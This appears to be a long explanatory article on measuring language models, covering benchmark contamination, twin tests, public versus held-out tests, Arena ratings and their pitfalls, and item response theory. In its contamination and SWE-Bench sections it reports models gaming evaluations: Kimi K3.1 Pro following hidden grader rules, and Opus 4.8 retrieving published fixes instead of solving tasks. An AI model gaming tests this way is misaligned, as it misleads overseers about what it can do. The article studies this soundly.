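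Apertus trailed the best open-weight models of similar size on most tests, and the gap depended heavily on the subject. After post-training, it was 7 points behind Llama 3.3 70B on SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge that Apertus's developers wrote, and 30 points behind on a set of competition mathematics problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that most of the other models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which helps with mathematics and coding, and Apertus had not. Among fully open base models, Apertus scored highest on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

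The base models of Apertus and Qwen2.5 72B are 18 points apart on MMLU. Neither missing reinforcement learning nor compute can explain this gap. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the shortcut formula, only about a quarter more than Apertus. The gap is 19 points on a multilingual version of MMLU, so the languages Apertus covers can't be the main reason. The remaining explanations are the choice of training data, the design of the model, and possibly test questions in Qwen's training text.

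Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with no closed models, so their results can't show which closed model first matched its scores. Amin's collected scores allow a rough comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA's main set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, scored 59.4 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84.0 per cent by the time Apertus came out. Apertus scored 30.6 per cent on the main set. If the two sets are similarly difficult, Apertus was more than 50 points behind the frontier at its release, and closed models had passed its score by 2024 at the latest.

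## Contamination and training to the test

The 18-point gap between Apertus and Qwen2.5 on MMLU could be partly due to MMLU questions in Qwen's training text. At least four practices can produce a score that looks too good, and each leaves different evidence, though people often blame "contamination" for any such score.

Contamination in the strict sense means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. It can happen by accident when developers collect web pages that quote test questions.

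A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known test, such as thousands of new problems in the same format. The model gains a real skill, but that skill may not carry over to tasks in another format.

A developer can tune to a public score by making many versions of a model, testing them all and keeping the one that scores best. This leaves no trace in the training data. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each would average 70 per cent on tests of 200 questions. Their scores on one test would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 76 per cent. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of a model tend to get the same questions right, but a developer can repeat the selection at every stage of training.

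Selective reporting means publishing only the flattering results. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the differences between their scores on ten tests have a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will seem to lead by nearly 4 points on average, even though every published score is true. An outside body can prevent this by choosing the tests in advance and publishing all the results.

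### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a typical search. The developers looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both a test item and a training document, extended each match as far as it went, and removed documents with high overlap. They found little contamination, but this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

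Outsiders usually don't have the training data, so they check whether a model recites the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the test's next questions in order, along with the official answers. In one case it reproduced a typing error. It recited 96 per cent of HumanEval and 80 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 9 per cent and 1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

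Qin and colleagues then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is too harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. A gentler approach is to use their figures to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the recited questions with its accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, it scored about 92 per cent on the recited questions and about 86 per cent on the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test of which ERNIE recited 85 per cent, the figures were 99 and 97 per cent. The model may have seen the other questions too, so these differences could understate the effect of contamination, but they show that a heavily contaminated score isn't necessarily hugely inflated.

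Measuring the effect properly takes an experiment. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on a secret fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh trained one version of a model on the secrets for half the tasks and another on the secrets for the other half, then compared the two on each task. Knowing the secrets raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, which suggests that leaked material can help even if the test's wording differs from the training text. But Singh repeated each secret 32 times in training, and the tasks were impossible to solve without it, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from a real benchmark score.

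### Twin tests and new questions

A twin test is a new set of questions that matches an old test in style and difficulty. If a model does much worse on the twin, its old score was probably inflated.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known matched test set, GSM1k, which contains 1,205 new arithmetic problems commissioned to match those in GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance, and people working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. But some models did up to 8 per cent worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at nearly every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

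Contamination explained only part of the drops in score. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar data or chosen model versions by their benchmark scores.

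A twin test can miss training on look-alike tasks, because that training can raise scores on both tests equally. Altering the tasks can expose habits that work only on the originals. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from May 2026. Qin and colleagues reran two Chinese models on both sets. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 per cent on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. But the altered tasks may be harder, and the rerun included no leading US model, so the drops can't show that Chinese developers train to the test more than others do.

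Qin and colleagues also found more specific signs in Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The task does not specify vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden marking program checks. A musician might guess such ranges, but in an earlier experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, the model kept following hidden rules even after the task had been edited to contradict those rules. It stated hidden rules in 23 per cent of its attempts, while its predecessor never did.

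Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. For this reason, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions. The method requires a reliable date for the end of training, which many developers don't publish. It also doesn't detect look-alike training, since the new questions usually have the same format as the old ones.

Models can rank differently on newly written tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch and never contributed to the software projects they involve. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that models' scores were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE and 30 on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination may explain only part of that fall.

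### The end of SWE-Bench Verified

Closed models are contaminated too. OpenAI created SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty problems and contamination as the reasons.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, each model reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much of them. OpenAI does not state how many problems the models could reproduce, so the test is evidence of contamination but does not show how widespread it is.

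The faulty problems help to show how contamination affects scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems. In more than a third of the 138, the marking program required particular details of the code, such as a function name that the task never mentioned, and could reject correct fixes. If the faulty problems could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent, or at most 86 on the 489 problems that CAISI uses. CAISI later measured Opus 4.8 at 87.1 and Mythos Preview at 89.6. A model can sometimes pass a faulty problem by luck, but memorising the original fix makes it much easier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the later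 version of the software that introduced the required parameter.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some of that rise may come from models looking up the answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding company Cursor, reports that in 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web instead of working it out. The model's scores dropped sharply when Jain's team blocked access to both.

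OpenAI supported its decision to abandon SWE-Bench Verified as faulty with published examples of recitation, including some from its own model, that other researchers can try to reproduce. Without these examples, a sceptic would have more reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding a poor result, since GPT-5.5 scored 6 points below Opus 4.8 on the benchmark in CAISI's tests.

### Public and held-out tests compared

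Developers can't train on a test's questions or tune to them directly if only the people who run the test can read them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight held out. Ihle (2026), who runs one of the held-out tests, WeirdML, announced the results in May.

Open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the held-out ones. These lags are based on about 110 data points, each the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score. Because no test covers every model, the analysts discarded a point if a missing model would probably have changed it. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged whether to keep each point, and the analysts overruled it several times, always to keep a point it had rejected.

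The analysis includes an audit of where the scores came from, which Opus 4.7 also wrote and the analysts lightly edited.

| Source of the scores | Public tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, same setup for every model | GPQA-Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly so, with a caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
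| Largely developers' own or submitted scores, or differing setups | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

Only six of the 17 tests meet the strictest standard. In the bottom row, four public tests and no held-out ones depend on weakly controlled scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, every score that marked an open-weight model reaching a new level came from public or self-reported sources. If those scores are too high, they shorten the measured lag on public tests even without contamination.

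Another bias favours closed models on both kinds of test. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually run more of them than open-weight models. This makes the measured lag of open-weight models too long.

There is other evidence that open-weight models do worse on held-out tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML alone, found that they had not caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview 11 months after its release. Gradient cites a footnote in which Epoch AI makes the same observation about public and held-out tests, and suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more to published tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, four months, is close to the figure for public tests.

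### Are the public scores inflated?

The analysts infer that open-weight developers are leaving test questions in their training data, training to the tests, or both. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Open-weight models really do trail by more on held-out tests.
2. Testers ran those models properly.
3. The public and held-out tests measure the same skills.
4. Neither side had access to the held-out questions.

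If all four are true, the remaining difference is that developers could read the public questions, and open-weight developers must have gained more from this than closed ones. If both had gained equally, every score would be too high, but the lag on public tests would still be about right.

The first premise is fairly secure, though the size of the difference is rough.

The second premise is doubtful because of how people test open-weight models. To keep test questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's own service and run the model on an outside host that promises not to keep the data. METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team all use such hosts. Bugs at these hosts can lower a model's scores, which makes the measured lag too long, especially on held-out tests. Comparing several hosts catches large errors but can miss small ones. The developer's own service isn't always reliable either.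 Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, mentions odd behaviour in Qwen 3.5 that may have come from errors on Alibaba's service.

Bad hosting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, and the model still trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on the held-out PortBench, compared with 6 on SWE-Bench Verified.

That comparison does not clearly meet the third premise, because porting a program to another language is a different job from fixing a bug. The 17 benchmarks have the same problem. Open-weight models lagged most on the three tests that the analysts classed as "reasoning", but all three were held-out, so the larger lag could be due to either the subject or the fact that the tests were kept private. Even among the six best-run tests, the public ones cover mathematics and science, while the held-out ones cover unusual programming problems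 and long tasks. This difference in skills could widen or narrow the measured gap. If closed models are better at unfamiliar work, the longer lag on held-out tests is real, and the public scores are accurate but cover too narrow a range of skills.

Keeping a test secret isn't always enough to produce a long measured lag. According to Gradient, the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranks third in the world on an index that Vals AI builds from held-out tests in fields such as finance, law and coding.

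The fourth premise is false for at least some of the tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's questions are not public, but testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. A tester can run an open-weight model without sending the questions to anyone. If closed developers trained on questions they had seen, their models would reach each score level too early, and the held-out lag would be too long.

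Secret tests also have faults that outsiders can't find. OpenAI discovered the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. With a secret test, everyone else has to trust the owner to check for faults. Faults that affect all models equally shrink the score gap but should leave the lag about the same. Faults that favour one kind of model could make both the gap and the lag larger or smaller.

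Poor hosting, leaked held-out questions and flattering self-reports all make the difference between the two lags look larger than it is. The four-month difference is therefore safer to use as a rough upper estimate of how inflated public results are than as a correction to them. The analysts speculate that the lag on real work may be longer still, because developers also train on tasks that resemble held-out tests and closed developers learn more from paying customers.

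GSM1k remains better evidence of inflation than the 17 benchmarks, because a twin test measures the same skill as the original. Open-weight families such as Phi did worse on the new questions, while the leading closed models did not. But this does not prove that closed developers kept their data clean. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models could solve the new problems anyway, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. All of these models are now far from the frontier, so a new twin test on today's open-weight and closed models would settle the question more directly than adding more unrelated benchmarks.

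Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects in April, assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed US companies do, because they want to look close behind. But Lambert considers it naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone, and calls their models "genuinely strong".

### Checking a model with published data

Anyone can search Apertus's published training data for questions from MMLU or any other test, including tests the developers never considered. If the search finds some, an analyst can compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest. Alibaba released Qwen2.5's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't run the same search to check whether contamination explains Qwen's lead over Apertus on MMLU. For closed models, outsiders have neither the data nor the weights.

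Published training data are especially important for Apertus because its developers trained it not to recite its training text. A recitation test like the one that detected contamination in ERNIE could therefore find nothing even if the data contained many test questions. Searching the data for the test questions avoids this problem, but it could still miss translated questions in the large non-English part.

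Both kinds of evidence are available for the Llemma mathematics models. Their developers published the training data and reported a very small number of GSM8K problems in it. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on GSM1k and found almost no drop from their GSM8K scores, so the leaked problems had made little difference to those scores.

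## Arena rank and rating at release

Visitors to an arena write their own requests, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. The operator ranks the models by their arena ratings. Developers and journalists like to quote a new model's rank, but the rating contains more information.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known arena opened as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now Arena. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started it, dates the launch to May 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how people vote there. The site chooses two models and labels them Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

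Ranking models by their percentage of wins would be unfair, since a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. Arenas use a Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model a strength, π. The chance that model A beats model B is

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The operator then puts them on a logarithmic scale, usually the one used in chess, where a model's rating is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, A's expected win rate is

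1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 40 rating points gives a win rate of about 56 per cent, 100 points about 64 per cent and 400 points about 91 per cent. Operators usually count a tie as half a win for each side.

The fit can compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100, the fit puts each pair 100 points apart. A is then 200 points above C and should win about 76 per cent of votes between the two. This assumes that a model's strength is the same against every opponent, which may be false if A is good at poetry and C at code.

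Expected win rates depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any expected win rate, so the operator can start the scale anywhere.

### Why a rating tells more than a rank

A model's rank depends on how many other models are in the table and how close their ratings are. In the June 2026 table in *From votes to a leaderboard*, from the French government's arena compar:IA, 61 points separate 9th place from 38th, but 56 points separate 107th from 109th. The arena opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*.

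One developer can fill several places. DeepSeek models hold 38th, 39th and 40th place in the French table, all with 1,058 points. The Alibaba model in 41st place would be 39th if DeepSeek had entered only one of them. Arena also often lists the same model at two levels of reasoning effort, which pushes lower-ranked models down in the same way.

A model also falls in the ranking as newer models are added. Apertus was 80th of 112 in the French table, with 962 points. It was released in September 2025, and 41 of the 79 models above it came out after that month. Of the 70 models in the table released by the end of that month, Apertus ranks 39th.

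Ranks also hide uncertainty. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, calculated from the models' confidence intervals:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Suppose a model's rating interval runs from 1,440 to 1,460. If three other models' intervals lie entirely above it and sixteen more overlap it, the model could rank anywhere from 4th to 20th. On compar:IA, the margin for Apertus's rank runs from about 72nd to 93rd.

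### Finding the rank on release day

Current tables don't show where an older model stood when it came out. Arena has released its published tables since May 2023 as a dataset, which makes it possible to look this up:

1. Choose one arena and category, such as overall text, and decide whether to use the ratings adjusted for style.
2. Find the first table that includes the model, and note its publication date as well as the model's release date.
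3. Record the model's rating, confidence interval and rank, the number of models listed, and the highest rating in the same table.
4. Subtract the model's rating from the highest one and convert the difference to a win rate.
5. Count the developers with a higher-rated model, so that several versions of one model count once.

A model may first appear in Arena's table days after its release because Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes. This delay can change which rivals the model is ranked against. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, DeepSeek V4 Pro joined the text table on 23 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that day, but Arena didn't add it until 27 April, so DeepSeek's first rank was calculated without it.

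Arena sometimes recalculates ratings after changing its methods or discarding votes. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings in four specialised arenas using only votes from that month onwards. A later table may therefore measure a model more accurately than the archived one, though the archived table is the right source for what people saw at release.

### The 2.7 per cent gap between the US and China

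The most widely quoted arena figure of 2026 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It puts the best US model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. It gives the 39-point difference as 2.7 per cent and concludes that the gap between the countries "has effectively closed".

Expressing the gap as a percentage of the rating is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. The 39-point gap is 2.7 per cent of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same gap would be 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4 per cent, even though the votes would be the same.

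The Index's figures for open-weight models have the same problem. It gives the 49 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 as 3.3 per cent in its summary and 3.4 per cent in the main text. The two figures match division by the higher and the lower rating. The win rate avoids the choice of denominator:

| Comparison in the AI Index | Gap in points | Index's percentage | Leader's expected win rate |
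|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed and open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed and open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

The US–China gap narrowed a great deal. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading US model scored above 1,300 points in May 2023 and the leading Chinese one below 1,000, which implies a US win rate of at least 85 per cent. That rate later fell to 56 per cent, at which voters still preferred the US model by a visible margin.

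Some press reports added to the confusion. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences between test scores, while the 2.7 per cent is a share of an arena rating, so comparing them can't show how much the gap fell.

Even the win rate doesn't show that the two countries' models are almost equally capable. If most visitors ask questions that both models answer well, a large difference on hard problems will have little effect on the votes.

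### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. LMArena, which operates Arena and has its own interest in the outcome, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

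**Private testing.** Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues collected votes from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google, though models sometimes misidentify themselves. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best, which inflates the score just as choosing the best of 20 versions on a benchmark does.

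The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one passage of their paper that selection raised the best rating in a simulation by about 100 points with ten versions, and in another that it raised it by about 50 points with twenty. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions can't reduce the gain. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

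LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against a similar opponent, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions would score roughly 14 points too high. New votes after release would remove that error. But if voters really prefer one version, for example because of its tone, new votes won't remove its advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the developer has found its best model. It makes the rating less useful for measuring capability, though, because the developer has selected for whatever pleases Arena's voters.

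To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That noise is a good reason to distrust ranks, since it put identical models several places apart.

Some models appear in far more Arena comparisons than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of all comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent for 83 open-weight models combined and 8.9 per cent for 41 fully open ones.

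LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9 per cent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

More appearances give a developer more of the visitors' requests to learn from, though they don't raise a rating by themselves. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of arena data. The version with no arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena. The version with 70 per cent arena data won 49.9 per cent, but its MMLU score was slightly lower. LMArena points out that another AI model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain with human voters. It is still reasonable evidence that developers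 can train for the kind of request Arena's visitors make.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The retirement rate was 87.8 per cent for open-weight models and 80 per cent for closed ones. The mix of requests also changes over time. Russian, for instance, grew from 1 per cent of requests in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A retired model keeps a rating based on the old mix, even if it would do better or worse on the new one. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. Retirement can therefore distort a ranking, but the simulation doesn't measure how many places on the real table were wrong.

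Arena has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. That September it began labeling models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. It also publishes a list of retired models.

Two of the paper's main demands remain unmet. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of a policy that Arena updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several private versions with no fixed limit, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Up to 80 per cent of battles may include an unreleased model. A high rating at release could therefore still come from choosing among many private versions that outsiders can't see.

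### Style, stricter voters and close races

Meta's Llama 4 showed how much style can affect Arena rank. In April 2025 an experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version's answers were full of emoji, and longer and more engaging than those of the version Meta released. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Developers that publish scores before releasing a model must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

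Arena can adjust for style by adding features such as answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit, which estimates each feature's effect on votes and removes it from the ratings. The AI Index used ratings adjusted this way. In May 2026 Arena made similar corrections for two biases in votes taken during ordinary chats. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. No such correction can be complete, because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason, such as including a step that the other one left out.

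Voters' standards can change too. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend during 2024. These results support using arenas to compare models, but suggest that satisfaction scores from different years may not mean the same thing.

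Stricter voters could still affect ratings, depending on how the operator treats "both are bad" votes. Suppose the operator counts them as ties, and one model always wins 64 per cent of the votes that pick a winner. Ignoring ordinary ties, the rise in the share of "both are bad" votes from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent would shrink the rating gap from 84 points to 76, even though people's preferences between the models hadn't changed.

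A few votes can decide the order at the top of the table. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a method that finds the most influential votes, deletes them and recalculates the ranking. Deleting a handful can be enough to change the top places. For example, if one model beats another in 504 of 1,000 votes, deleting nine of its wins reverses their order. Losing nine random votes would rarely do this, so the result describes the worst case, which matters because people may try to manipulate the vote. Arena has filtered out voters with abnormal patterns since September 2025, but a lead of a few points is still too small to support a claim of first place.

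### Models from public supercomputers

BLOOM has no arena rating at release because it came out ten months before Chatbot Arena opened. It would also have been poorly suited to the arena because it often kept generating text after finishing an answer.

Arena doesn't seem to have listed Apertus either. Its changelog covers July 2025 to late October 2026, including the first 13 months after Apertus's release, and has no entry for the model. It also has no entry for BLOOM or for EuroLLM, a European model trained on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. Arena could still have listed BLOOM between 2023 and mid-2025, and the archived tables could show whether it did.

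The correct entry for Apertus in a table of Arena ratings is "not listed", which doesn't mean it ranks last. Apertus seems to meet Arena's published conditions, since its weights are public, but Arena doesn't promise to list every model that qualifies. Someone also has to run the model for visitors and gather at least 1,000 votes. Arena did list OLMo 3, a fully open model from the non-profit institute Ai2, so a model isn't ruled out for having published training data or a non-commercial developer.

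The French arena does include Apertus and EuroLLM.

| Model in compar:IA's table, June 2026 | Release | Rating | Rank of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model released by September 2025 (Mistral) | August 2025 | 1,146 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,058 | 38 |
| EuroLLM 22B | December 2025 | 994 | 69 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 962 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 959 | 82 |
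| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 862 | 103 |

Apertus's rating on compar:IA was 184 points below that of the best model of its time, a Mistral model. If compar:IA uses the usual 400-point scale, French voters would prefer the Mistral model to Apertus about 74 per cent of the time. Apertus had about the same rating as Llama 3.3 70B, although it trailed that model by 17 points on GSM8K and 18 on MMLU. Its training in many languages may have helped, since about 89 per cent of requests on compar:IA are in French.

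These ratings are a poor guide to performance on hard problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, but in the French table it is 5 points below Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from March 2025. According to compar:IA, its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers. Many of its visitors come from schools and universities and may care more about clear French than about difficult science.

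Apertus's 962 points cannot go into Arena's table, because the two arenas have different voters and starting points. Apertus and Llama 3.3 scored about the same on the French arena, so an analyst could guess that they would also score about the same on Arena. That guess assumes that voters worldwide would judge the pair as French voters did. Llama would probably do better than Apertus on Arena, which has more coding and mathematics.

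## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Llama 3.3 70B could link two arenas because it had roughly the same rating as Apertus on one of them. Benchmark results from different years also need links, because testers rarely give a 2026 model the tests of 2022, which would be too easy for it, and a 2022 model would score close to zero on most tests written in 2026. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

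A composite index can still place all these models on one scale if enough of them share tests. CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams.

### Inferring a missing score

In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

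The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, θ, and each extra unit of θ multiplies its odds of success by *e*, about 2.7, on every task. CAISI's charts use a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, so one unit of θ is about 174 points.

Suppose an older model took only one of two tests, and all the questions within each test are equally hard.

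| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | not tested |
| Newer model | 90% | 50% |

On test 1, the older model's odds of success are 4 and the newer model's are 9, which is 2.25 times as high. The theory assumes this ratio holds on every task. The newer model's odds on test 2 are 1, so the older model's should be 1/2.25, or 0.44, which gives a score of 31 per cent. On CAISI's scale, the newer model is 141 points ahead, and test 2 is 382 points harder than test 1.

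The inferred score is much less certain than a measured one, because it depends on three other scores. If each test had 100 questions, chance alone would give the inferred score a 95 per cent range of about 15 to 52 per cent.

Contamination can also spread through the links. If leaked questions had raised the newer model's score on test 1 from 85 to 90 per cent, the older model's inferred score on test 2 would be 31 per cent when it should be 41. The older model would look worse than it is, even though its own score was clean.

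With dozens of models and tests, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI fitted its overall scale for the GLM-5.2 assessment to results on individual tasks from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it saved work by running only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cyber test, and using the same method to infer the score of 32 per cent.

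The analyst still has to decide how much each test counts. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. One abstract reasoning test can therefore count as much as three mathematics tests combined. These weights are reasonable, but another body could choose different ones and get a different ranking.

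The rule that 400 points mean ten times the odds applies to a single task, not to a whole test. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 95 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones, for a total score of 50 per cent. A model 400 points stronger would solve 99.5 per cent of the easy tasks and about 34 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of about 67 per cent. The odds calculated from its total score would only be about twice as high, even though its odds on each task would be ten times as high. This probably explains why GPT-5.5's odds on PortBench are only 4.5 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although its 460-point lead implies 14 times the odds on a given task.

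### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI works from whole-test scores, because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. Its equation therefore needs an extra number for each test:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

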